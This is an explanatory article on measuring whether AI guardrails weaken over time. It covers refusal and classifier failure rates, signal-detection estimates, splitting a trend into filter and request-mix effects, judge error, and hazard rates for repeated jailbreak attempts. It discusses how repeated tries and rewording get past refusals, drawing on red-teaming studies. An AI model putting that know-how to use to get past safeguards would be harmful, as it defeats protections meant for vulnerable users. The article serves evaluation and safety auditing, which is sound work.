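# Measuring whether AI guardrails weaken over time, and telling a weaker filter from a change in the requests

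## What guardrails do, and what it means for one to weaken

A guardrail is anything that stops an AI system from giving a harmful answer. Chatbot developers mainly build guardrails by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running safety classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block the ones they score as harmful. No guardrail catches everything. The failure rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Papers on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points, call it the attack success rate. The failure rate should rise when a guardrail weakens, but it can also rise when the guardrail hasn't changed.

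In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may at first point a user who mentions suicidal intent to a crisis hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* carried the same statement from a spokesperson, while the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide were suing the company. OpenAI gave no rates, so the size of the loss is unknown.

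One way to test the claim is to take many conversations and compare the failure rates at the first, tenth and hundredth messages. A rising rate would fit OpenAI's account, but the people still typing at message 100 are an unusual group, and by then they may be asking for different things. A more careful test would send the same request at several points in a conversation and compare the answers.

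Two months later, OpenAI reported its own test in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The test used long conversations selected because models were likely to fail on them, and OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable there. The company also says that the safety of the October version of GPT-5 held up better over long conversations. This gives some support to the August statement, since it implies that the earlier version held up worse. The next update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), is less helpful because it gives no starting figures. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could be a move from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

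### Trained refusals, classifiers and judges

A trained refusal comes from the model itself, not from a separate program running beside it. The model has learned to decline certain requests, and whether it does so depends on its whole input: the request, the earlier messages, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). A model may also refuse a request only some of the time. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) sorted requests by the share of variants that a model refused, with middle bands for requests that it usually, but not always, refuses or answers. For a request in one of those bands, a refusal at message 3 and a harmful answer at message 60 may differ only by chance, with the probability of refusal unchanged.

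A model can also answer a request to different degrees. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which can be partial or high-level answers that leave out the dangerous detail. An answer that isn't a refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean the guardrail failed.

Classifiers differ mainly in what they read. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input classifier, which labels the user's request safe or unsafe before the model receives it and so has no access to the model's answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents an output classifier to cover the answer. It gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a probability of being unsafe as the model produces it, and the operator can cut the answer off partway.

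Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found gaps when its classifiers read questions and answers separately, because some answers look harmless without the question. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an "exchange" classifier that reads both together. This classifier cut successful attacks by human red-teamers by more than half, but it required 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a lightweight screen that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. The screen can flag exchanges more readily because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

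The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a guardrail refuses or blocks. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers raised this rate by 0.38 percentage points, while the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of real traffic. The conference paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on all production traffic, which is nearly the same measure if almost all traffic is harmless.

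Somebody also has to decide what counts as harmful. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early paper on classifiers for both inputs and outputs, lists as prerequisites a taxonomy of risks and guidelines on what is allowed within each. A developer who rewrites the guidelines changes what gets through, even if the classifier is as accurate as before.

Commercial systems stack these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written just before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abuse. Anyone who claims that "the guardrail" weakened therefore needs to say which layer they mean. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, mostly measure the model without its production classifiers. Users might never encounter a weakness found in these tests, and a broken classifier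 would not change the scores.

The layers can also change in the middle of a chat. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who compares message 1 with message 60 in the live product may therefore be comparing two different models.

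Measurement also needs a judge, which is the person, rule or model that labels each answer as harmful, safe or a refusal. Judges make errors too. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that its moderation models can flag a refusal merely because it discusses harmful content.

### Three clocks

"Over time" can mean at least three things. OpenAI's August statement is about depth, the position of a message in a conversation.

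Time can also be counted in attempts by one user, who may start over with each one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands attackers who adapt to its answers, given different numbers of attempts. The model succeeds with a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n, so its score cannot rise as n grows, whether or not the guardrail weakens.

Guardrails can also change over calendar time, as developers replace models and retune classifiers, often under the same product name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October 2025, on the same tests. The share of answers that stayed within policy rose from 0.805 to 0.890 for self-harm instructions and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health conversations, but fell from 0.933 to 0.925 for extremism. The mental health gain is large,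 but it doesn't show how much the average user's experience changed, because OpenAI built that test around cases that its existing models handled badly and the October update targeted the same area.

Results on one timescale don't carry over to another. The October version's guardrails could hold better than the August version's at every conversation length and still weaken as a conversation gets longer. In practice, the timescales also overlap. A user making a fifth attempt may be deep in a conversation, and the developer may have released an update since the first attempt.

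### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory can be used to define what "weaker" means. In this model, a guardrail gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those that score above a threshold. This is roughly how a classifier works. OpenAI's moderation models, for example, return a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. For a trained refusal, the score is a modelling device that researchers infer from behaviour.

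Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, harmless requests average 0, harmful ones average 2, and the threshold is 1. The guardrail then refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. The table shows two ways the guardrail could come to refuse fewer harmful requests.

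| Situation | Threshold | Harmful average | Refusal rate, harmful | Refusal rate, harmless | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold goes up | 1.5 | 2 | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harmful requests score lower | 1 | 1.5 | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If every request that gets past the guardrail receives a harmful answer, the failure rate rises from 16% to 31% in both cases. The difference shows in the harmless requests, because a higher threshold lets more of them through too, which reduces false refusals.

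The last two columns are the standard estimates, which need only the two refusal rates. Write H for the rate on harmful requests, FA (false alarms) for the rate on harmless ones, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ estimates sensitivity and c estimates the threshold, with a lower c meaning that the guardrail refuses more readily. In the bottom row, c rises to 0.25 even though the threshold did not change. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines c as the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint has fallen from 1 to 0.75.

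Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these formulas to 13 models. They held the requests fixed for each model and varied the system prompt, using eight kinds of instruction at three levels of clarity. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average c of 0.30 and prompts that stressed answering gave 0.55, a difference that ran the same way in all 13 models. Going from vague instructions to explicit ones with a fallback rule lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and left d′ roughly where it was, at 2.36 and 2.41. Put back through the formulas, those averages correspond to refusing about 75% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests under the vague prompts, and about 80% and 6% under the most explicit. An auditor with only the harmful requests to look at might well have credited the clearer prompt with a better filter. (The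 missing 20–25% isn't a failure rate, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe partial help as non-refusals.)

Developers also move thresholds on purpose. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that some content got past its blocking because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and that it was tuning the thresholds in response. Lowering a threshold to catch more harmful requests also makes the guardrail refuse more harmless ones. If harmful requests average 1.5 in the example, the threshold must drop to 0.5 to bring refusals of harmful requests back to 84%, and the guardrail then refuses 31% of harmless requests. OpenAI may have done something similar with a later model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card in which the company reports adjusting refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after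 observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals). Such an adjustment can keep the failure rate flat while sensitivity falls, but false refusals then rise. The threshold may even depend on who is asking, since OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

The formulas assume that both groups have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) covers the case where the spreads differ. If the harmful requests in the example have a standard deviation of 1.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 moves the computed d′ from 1.67 to 1.83, so sensitivity appears to improve even though only the threshold has changed. One remedy is to plot the two refusal rates against each other at many thresholds and measure the area under the curve, which requires no assumption about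 the shape of the groups. This is easy with a classifier that outputs scores, but hard with a model that only refuses or answers.

The bottom row of the table presents a bigger difficulty, because two different causes could produce it. An update may have made the filter worse at recognising harmful requests, so that the same words now score 1.5 instead of 2. Or the filter may be unchanged, and users who met refusals may have learned to express the same aims in milder words, which score 1.5. In both cases the guardrail refuses 69% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, and d′ is 1.5. More data of the same kind would only make the two rates more precise. The false refusal rate rules out a pure threshold change, which would have lowered it to 7%, but it can't distinguish a weaker filter from disguised requests. Telling these apart requires sending the old requests again. The guardrail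 would still refuse 84% of them if the users changed, but only 69% if the filter did.

So d′ depends on both the guardrail and the set of requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth note this about their own results. They tested ten models on 850 requests and the three most advanced ones on 28 to 30, and their absolute estimates of d′ changed when they matched the requests.

### Four causes of a trend

A rise or fall in the failure rate, on any of the clocks, can come from the filter, the requests, selection or scoring.

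The filter changes when the system treats the same requests differently. Examples include safety training that fades with depth, a new model version, a changed threshold and a switch of model during a chat.

The requests change when people ask for different things or word them differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) separates measurements on live traffic, which pick up shifts in user behaviour, from offline tests on prepared conversations. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor offline and slightly better live, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the live result. A change in requests is harder to detect in long conversations, because the same words can amount to a different request later on. OpenAI points out that a question that looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after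 earlier signs of distress. If a model answers that question at both message 1 and message 40, its behaviour hasn't changed, but only the later answer may be a failure.

Selection changes which users, conversations or prompts remain in the data. It affects which people reach message 100, and it also affects which prompts end up in a test set. The fixed jailbreak prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says lower scores for those earlier models are to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data, which guards against Astra having been trained on similar prompts. But the prompts were still designed to break the older models, so some unknown part of Astra's lead is due to selection.

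Scoring changes when the judge or the policy it applies changes. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. Several of these causes can act at once and cancel each other out. For example, a filter that gets worse while its users start making milder requests may show no trend.

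## Separating a change in the filter from a change in the requests

Arithmetic can separate two of these causes, a change in the filter and a change in the requests, as long as someone has sorted the requests into kinds and counted how often each kind receives a harmful answer. The overall failure rate F is then a weighted average. If sₖ is the share of harmful requests that belong to kind k, and fₖ is the failure rate on that kind, then

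F = Σ sₖ fₖ

Suppose an auditor sorts harmful requests into mild, medium and severe ones and measures a chatbot twice, some months apart.

| Kind of request | Share, early | Share, later | Failure rate, early | Failure rate, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| Severe | 10% | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

The failure rate rose by 5.7 percentage points. The filter can't account for all of that, because no kind of request became more than 4 points likelier to get a harmful answer. To find the filter's part, the auditor works out a rate that nobody observed, which is what the early filter would have let through if it had faced the later mix: 0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.9%. Going from 3.7% to 7.9% changes only the mix, so the mix effect is 4.2 points. Going from 7.9% to 9.4% changes only the failure rates,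 so the filter effect is 1.5 points. With a prime marking the later period,

F′ − F = Σ (s′ₖ − sₖ) fₖ + Σ s′ₖ (f′ₖ − fₖ)

where the first sum is the mix effect and the second is the filter effect.

The auditor could just as well have started with the filter. Facing the early mix, the later filter would have had a failure rate of 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% + 0.1 × 24% = 4.3%. On this route the filter effect is only 0.6 points and the mix effect is 5.1:

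F′ − F = Σ sₖ (f′ₖ − fₖ) + Σ (s′ₖ − sₖ) f′ₖ

Both routes add up to 5.7 points, but the filter effect is two and a half times as large on one as on the other. The estimates differ because the filter got worse at the kinds of requests that became more common. Its 4-point loss on severe requests applies to 10% of requests in the early mix and 30% in the later one. Multiplying each kind's change in share by its change in failure rate gives 0.1 points for medium requests and 0.8 for severe ones, which add up to the 0.9-point gap between the two filter effects. This interaction comes from both changes at once, and the data give no basis for assigning it to either.

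Statisticians handle the interaction in different ways. A labour economics paper, *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (2012), proposes a formula that reports it separately, which here would mean 4.2 points for the mix, 0.6 for the filter and 0.9 for their interaction. A manual from the U.S. Census Bureau, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, leaves out interaction terms on the grounds that main effects alone are easier to interpret. Often the better guide is the question the auditor wants to answer. The weaker filter makes a difference of 1.5 points with today's requests, but the update would have made a difference of 0.6 if people had gone on asking for the same things.

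### Comparing both periods on the requests they share

Real requests rarely fall neatly into three kinds, and some appear in only one of the two periods. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) address both problems in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They designed their method for prediction models that make more errors on new data than on their training data, and they tried it on census records and satellite images, not on guardrails. But the same algebra applies if we replace the training data with early requests, the new data with later requests, and errors with harmful answers.

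Their remedy for the problem of order is to compare the two filters on a third mix, the shared distribution, which gives most weight to requests that are common in both periods. If p is a request's share in the early mix and q its share in the later one, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to

p × q / (p + q)

In the example, the shared mix is 56.6% mild, 26.7% medium and 16.7% severe. The early filter would fail on 5.24% of these requests and the later filter on 6.17%, so the filter effect is 0.93 points. The remaining 4.77 points are the mix effect. Moving from the early mix to the shared one, at the early failure rates, adds 1.54 points, and moving from the shared mix to the later one, at the later failure rates, adds 3.23.

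The auditor no longer has to choose an order but must choose a formula for the shared mix. Cai and colleagues say that other formulas are possible and that their conclusions weren't very sensitive to the choice. One of their alternatives, which weights each kind of request by the smaller of its two shares, gives a filter effect of 0.86 points here.

The method also works without predefined kinds of request. The auditor trains a classifier to predict which period a request came from, and requests it can't confidently assign to either period count as shared. With samples of equal size, the auditor weights each early request by the estimated probability that it came from the later period, and each later request by the estimated probability that it came from the earlier one. An early severe request would have a weight of 0.75 and an early mild one 0.36. The result still depends on which features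 of a request the classifier can detect.

Requests that occur in only one period have a weight of zero in the shared distribution, so they drop out of the filter effect and count entirely towards the mix effect. Suppose a tenth of the later requests concern a tool that didn't exist in the early period, and half of these get harmful answers. The method counts those failures as part of the mix effect, but nobody knows whether the early filter would have blocked such requests. If the filter had weakened only on the new requests, the method would show no filter effect.

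In one of the census experiments, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. Their method attributed 17.2 points of lost accuracy to people who were rare or absent in the training data, and almost nothing to a changed relationship between a person's characteristics and employment. This was correct, but they knew that because they had built the shift themselves. The training data contained nobody over 25, so it couldn't have shown whether the relationship had changed for older people. If two periods have no requests in common, the method can't validly split a change between the filter and the requests at all.

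### More than two factors

An auditor may want to divide the mix effect further, for example into language, topic and conversation length. The number of possible orders then grows from two with two factors to six with three and 24 with four. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) average over all of them using the Shapley value. This rule from game theory divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. In the worked example, it attributes 4.65 points to the mix and 1.05 to the filter.

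With the Shapley value, the parts add up to the total, a factor that didn't change gets zero, and swapping the two periods only reverses the signs. A fixed order lacks the last property. An auditor who always changes the mix first gets 4.2 and 1.5 points when working forwards in time, but 5.1 and 0.6 when working backwards.

Zhang and colleagues' method requires strong assumptions. The analyst must know the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and must have observed every variable in it. The factors must shift independently of one another, and anything that occurs in the new data must also have been possible in the old. Their example shows why the graph matters. A model predicts Y from X, and its error grows. This could happen because X influences Y and the distribution of X has changed, or because Y influences X and the distribution of Y has changed. The error grows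 by the same amount in both cases, but the correct attribution differs, and observational data generally can't show which case holds.

They also checked whether an attribution could guide a repair. They removed some of the older patients from intensive care data from the American Midwest, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths, and applied it to hospitals in the South. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older patients to the training data closed 36.6% of the gap. This is one semi-artificial case, but it is a better test than checking that the parts add up, which they do by construction.

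*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) splits the change in performance in two stages and doesn't require the causal graph. The first stage separates a change in the cases from a change in how outcomes depend on them, always in that order, so it would give 4.2 and 1.5 on the worked example. The second stage scores each variable by how well a hypothetical shift in it explains why performance changed more for some groups of cases than for others. Without a graph, the form of that shift is an assumption, but the method at least checks how well the shift fits the data.

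The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the top-level split for rates in 1955, and the worked example essentially follows her method. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder used regression to split pay gaps between two groups of workers, an approach now called the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The part of the gap that comes from differences in the workers' characteristics, such as schooling, corresponds to the mix effect, and the part that comes from differences in how much each characteristic affects pay corresponds to the filter effect.

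Feng and colleagues note that methods of this family usually assume a particular form for the relationships, such as a straight line. They compared Oaxaca-Blinder with their own method in two simulations. In the first, they shifted only one variable, and a second variable moved because it depended on the first. Oaxaca-Blinder gave more importance to the second variable, while their method picked the first. They attribute this mistake to Oaxaca-Blinder not checking whether a hypothetical shift is a good explanation. In the second simulation, they changed how the outcome depended on the variables, and Oaxaca-Blinder ranked lowest the variable that their method ranked highest. They attribute that mistake to assuming the wrong form. They also studied hospital data, where a model that predicted readmissions was 70% accurate on general patients but only 53% accurate on heart failure patients. Nearly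 every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, but their method traced most of the shift in diagnoses to two of them. This matters for an auditor with a large log, because chatbot logs from two months will probably also differ in dozens of ways, most of which have little to do with the failure rate.

Their method also produces confidence intervals, which auditors need because harmful answers are rare. If the auditor in the example had only 1,000 harmful requests from each period, 100 of the early ones and 300 of the later ones would be severe. The rise from 20% to 24% would then have a standard error of about 4.7 points, larger than the rise.

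### What the split needs

Even with unlimited data, the rise from 20% to 24% on severe requests needn't come from the filter. The split requires both enough overlap between the two periods and a record of everything that makes a request hard to refuse. Suppose that "severe" covers plainly worded requests, which get through 10% of the time, and subtle ones, which get through 30% of the time. If the two types are equally common at first, the failure rate on severe requests is 20%. If subtle requests later make up 70%, the rate rises to 24% even though the filter hasn't changed. The same shift can explain the rise on medium requests, for instance if plain and subtle ones get through 2.5% and 7.5% of the time. The auditor would still report a filter effect of 0.6 or 1.5 points, although the true effect is zero.

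Cai and colleagues produced this error on purpose. They trained an employment model on people in West Virginia, left education out of the data, and applied the model in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Their method attributed 6.3 points of the loss to a changed relationship between the model's inputs and employment, although the relevant difference was between the two states' populations. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. With a guardrail, the missing variable might be the earlier part of the conversation.

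The split also assumes that the judge scores answers the same way in both periods. Suppose the judge made no errors in the early period but later started to label 5% of the safe answers to severe requests as harmful. Since 80% of severe requests received safe answers, this would add 4 points to the measured failure rate, again raising it from 20% to 24%. The table would look the same whether the increase came from a weaker filter, subtler requests or a stricter judge.

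### When users respond to the filter

Even with a perfect record, the split can't show what caused the rise, because the filter can affect the mix. Suppose an update makes severe requests succeed slightly more often, people notice and tell others, and the share of severe requests climbs from 10% to 30% as a result. The split still assigns most of the 5.7-point rise to the mix, even though none of it would have happened without the update. If restoring the old filter also made people lose interest, it could undo the whole rise rather than the 0.6 or 1.5 points that the split suggests.

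A change in the filter can also change the requests, so an improved filter can come with a higher failure rate. Suppose the developer tightens the filter, so that severe requests fail 15% of the time instead of 20%, and medium ones 4% instead of 5%. Many people who meet refusals give up, especially those with mild requests, and the mix moves to 40/30/30 as before. The failure rate rises from 3.7% to 6.1%. If the early period had 1,000 requests and the number of severe ones stayed at 100, the later period has only about 333 requests, and harmful answers fall from 37 to about 20.

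The result also depends on how the auditor defines a kind of request, because people can reword what they ask for. Suppose people with severe aims learn to phrase them more gently, and the filter treats every phrasing exactly as it did before. Severe requests now succeed more often, which an auditor who sorts requests by aim counts as a filter effect, while one who sorts by exact wording sees new requests and counts a mix effect. Sorting by wording fits the definition of a filter effect better, since the filter hasn't changed how it treats any given request. But it leaves little overlap between the periods, because people seldom type the same sentence twice.

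In Zhang and colleagues' terms, all these cases break the assumption that the factors shift independently. An auditor can use conversation logs to see how much users adapt, and can replace the calculated 7.9% and 4.3% with measured rates by replaying each period's requests through both versions of the filter. But a replay uses the original requests, so it can't show what people would have asked with a different filter.

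### Whether two failure rates measure the same quantity

All of this assumes that the early and later failure rates are comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published attack success rates often aren't comparable. They start from the premise that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that researchers should define the quantity it estimates before comparing it with anything.

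The definition of attack success rate has three parts, together called a probabilistic threat model: an ideal rule for which answers count as harmful, a distribution of harmful goals from which the test prompts come, and a set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. A real test only approximates this, using a fallible judge instead of the ideal rule and a finite list of prompts instead of the distribution. Researchers also have to decide how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure. Despite its name, the rate usually gives the share of goals that an attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

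Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rates are sound estimates of those quantities. To illustrate the first condition, they describe a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be a worthless comparison however many patients took part.

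Whether a comparison is coherent depends on the claim it is meant to support. They note that success rates for two categories of risk can come from prompts of very different difficulty, so a gap between them shows little about the system. If both sets of prompts come from real use, however, the gap does show how much more often users receive one type of harmful answer than the other. The same reasoning applies when comparing two periods. The rise from 3.7% to 9.4% shows how much more often harmful requests succeeded, but not whether the guardrail weakened.

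Their main evidence on coherence is a case study of repeated sampling. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. They generated 392 answers to each prompt for their own attack and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge, but they generated only one answer for the established attack. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better.

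To find out how much the repetition mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 prompts. They collected 49 answers to each prompt under each of the original 49 sampling settings, which control how random the model's answers are, and added some settings that were more random. The success rate of a single answer stayed around 20% except at the most random settings, though it rose more clearly on the smaller 7B model. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers increased as the answers became more random.

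An average can hide this because prompts differ. If 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether each prompt gets one answer or 49. If every prompt instead succeeds 20% of the time, the rate for one answer is still 20%, but with 49 answers practically every prompt succeeds at least once. In the experiment, more random settings moved the model some way from the first situation towards the second. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when there are 49 tries. A guardrail could change in the same way between two versions. Accurate measurements would then show a flat rate for single answers and a rising rate for many attempts.

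They then took 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attack methods and, with no attack added, sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original comparison, the best attack had reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and newer models may resist much better. But the result suggests that some of the success credited to clever attacks came from the number of tries.

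A measurement can be invalid because of its prompts or its judge. A high success rate on prompts that are borderline or clearly allowed isn't evidence of a weak guardrail. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that OpenAI's ban on political campaigning wasn't working. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the policy that probably applied at the time, and found that a helpful answer would clearly have broken it for only one. Seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it, and two were clearly allowed.

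For the judge, they give a formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge labels as harmful, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels as harmful. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Its true positive rate is 76% and its false positive rate is 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this difference, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system. An auditor who compares two versions of the same chatbot needs to do this too, because the judge may make more mistakes on the new version's writing style.

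Repeating the same test isn't enough to ensure that it measures the same thing each time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer whose new model happens to have the benchmark in its training data. The prompts and scoring are unchanged, but the new result no longer measures what the old one did. They also point out that a test doesn't always have to be identical to measure the same thing. To measure toxic language in Canada, researchers need different procedures for English and French but one definition of toxicity. Likewise, an auditor who follows a guardrail for years may have to replace some of the prompts to keep measuring the same thing.

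## Trends that repeated attempts produce when nothing has changed

A user who keeps trying will usually get past a guardrail in the end, even if the guardrail never weakens. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer, whatever happened before. The chance that the guardrail holds n times in a row is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer within n attempts is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

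If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past a guardrail, a user's chance of succeeding at least once is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. A chart of the share of users who have succeeded so far would keep climbing, even though the guardrail is no more likely to fail at attempt 50 than at attempt 1. A rising cumulative curve therefore doesn't show that the guardrail has weakened.

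Chouldechova and colleagues found that repetition alone can raise a success rate, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the rise can depend on the judge. In their main benchmark, they sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests with no attack added, and all three judges found that none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times in the same words. One judge, a Qwen3 model, counted half of the requests as successful. Another, which only checks for refusal phrases, counted all 50, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. Repetition also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of mislabeling at least one of 100 safe answers.

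### Hazard

The hazard is the chance of a first failure at a given attempt, among cases with no failure so far. If n cases have held up to attempt t and d of them fail there, the hazard hₜ is d/n. With a constant 2% risk, it stays at 2% however long people keep trying, so it is a better quantity to plot than cumulative success. The share of cases that survive t attempts is

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

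*TAF-MED* (2026) gives enough counts to work this out for real conversations with language models. It covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user says they intend to treat themselves. An automated judge labelled every answer.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers at this turn | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| At least one unsafe answer so far | 26.4% | about 66% | 71.6% |
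| Hazard | 26.4% | 53.7% | 16.6% |

At turn 3, 53.1% of the answers were unsafe, but only about a tenth of those were the first failure in their conversation. Of the 2,915 conversations that were safe at turn 1, 1,565 failed at turn 2, and 224 of the remaining 1,350 failed at turn 3. Conversations that had stayed safe for two turns therefore failed at turn 3 much less often (16.6%) than conversations overall.

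The hazard may have dropped from 54% to 17% because the models became firmer after turn 2, or because the conversations most likely to fail had already failed. At turn 2, follow-ups that appealed to what other people do got unsafe answers 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for follow-ups about obtaining medicines. The conversations that reached turn 3 without a failure therefore included a larger share of the kinds that get unsafe answers less often.

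### When the cases differ in risk

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 conversations. Half are fragile, with a 30% chance of failing in every round, and half are sturdy, with a 1% chance. In round 1, 150 fragile and 5 sturdy conversations fail, so the hazard is 15.5%. By round 6, only 84 fragile conversations are left, along with about 475 sturdy ones. About 30 of these fail, so the hazard is 5.4%. The hazard has fallen by almost two thirds because most of the fragile conversations have already failed, even though no conversation's risk has changed.

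*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples of this effect from several fields. The rate at which released convicts reoffend falls over time. People may be gradually reforming, but the same curve appears if some have reformed completely, the others haven't at all, and each person's risk is constant. The high-risk group returns to prison early, so those still free are increasingly low-risk. Machines may likewise break down less often after their first months because the defective ones failed at the start.

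Selection can also hide a real weakening. If every conversation's risk in the example grew by a tenth each round, it would be 61% higher in round 6 than in round 1, but the pooled hazard would still fall from 15.5% to 6.1%.

Vaupel and Yashin also describe how progress can look like failure: better medicine for the young can raise death rates among the old, because more frail people reach old age. A guardrail update could have a similar effect. Suppose the update prevents every failure in round 1 but leaves each conversation's risk in later rounds unchanged. All 500 fragile conversations now reach round 2, so the overall hazard there is 15.5% instead of 13.0%, and in round 6 it is 6.8% instead of 5.4%. An auditor who looks only at long conversations would conclude that the update weakened the guardrail.

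There is good evidence that harmful prompts differ in this way. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 prompts against several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. Each prompt's results fitted a constant chance of success per attempt, so the probability that the prompt had never succeeded shrank by the same factor each time. Averaged over all the prompts, this probability fell much more slowly and followed a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to a small fraction of prompts with very low chances of success, which make up more and more of the prompts that have not yet succeeded. Llama 3 8B was an exception, which they attribute to every prompt succeeding against it within the allowed number of attempts.

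A Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, describes this kind of variation with two parameters, α and β. If prompts' chances of success follow it, the hazard at attempt t is

α / (α + β + t − 1)

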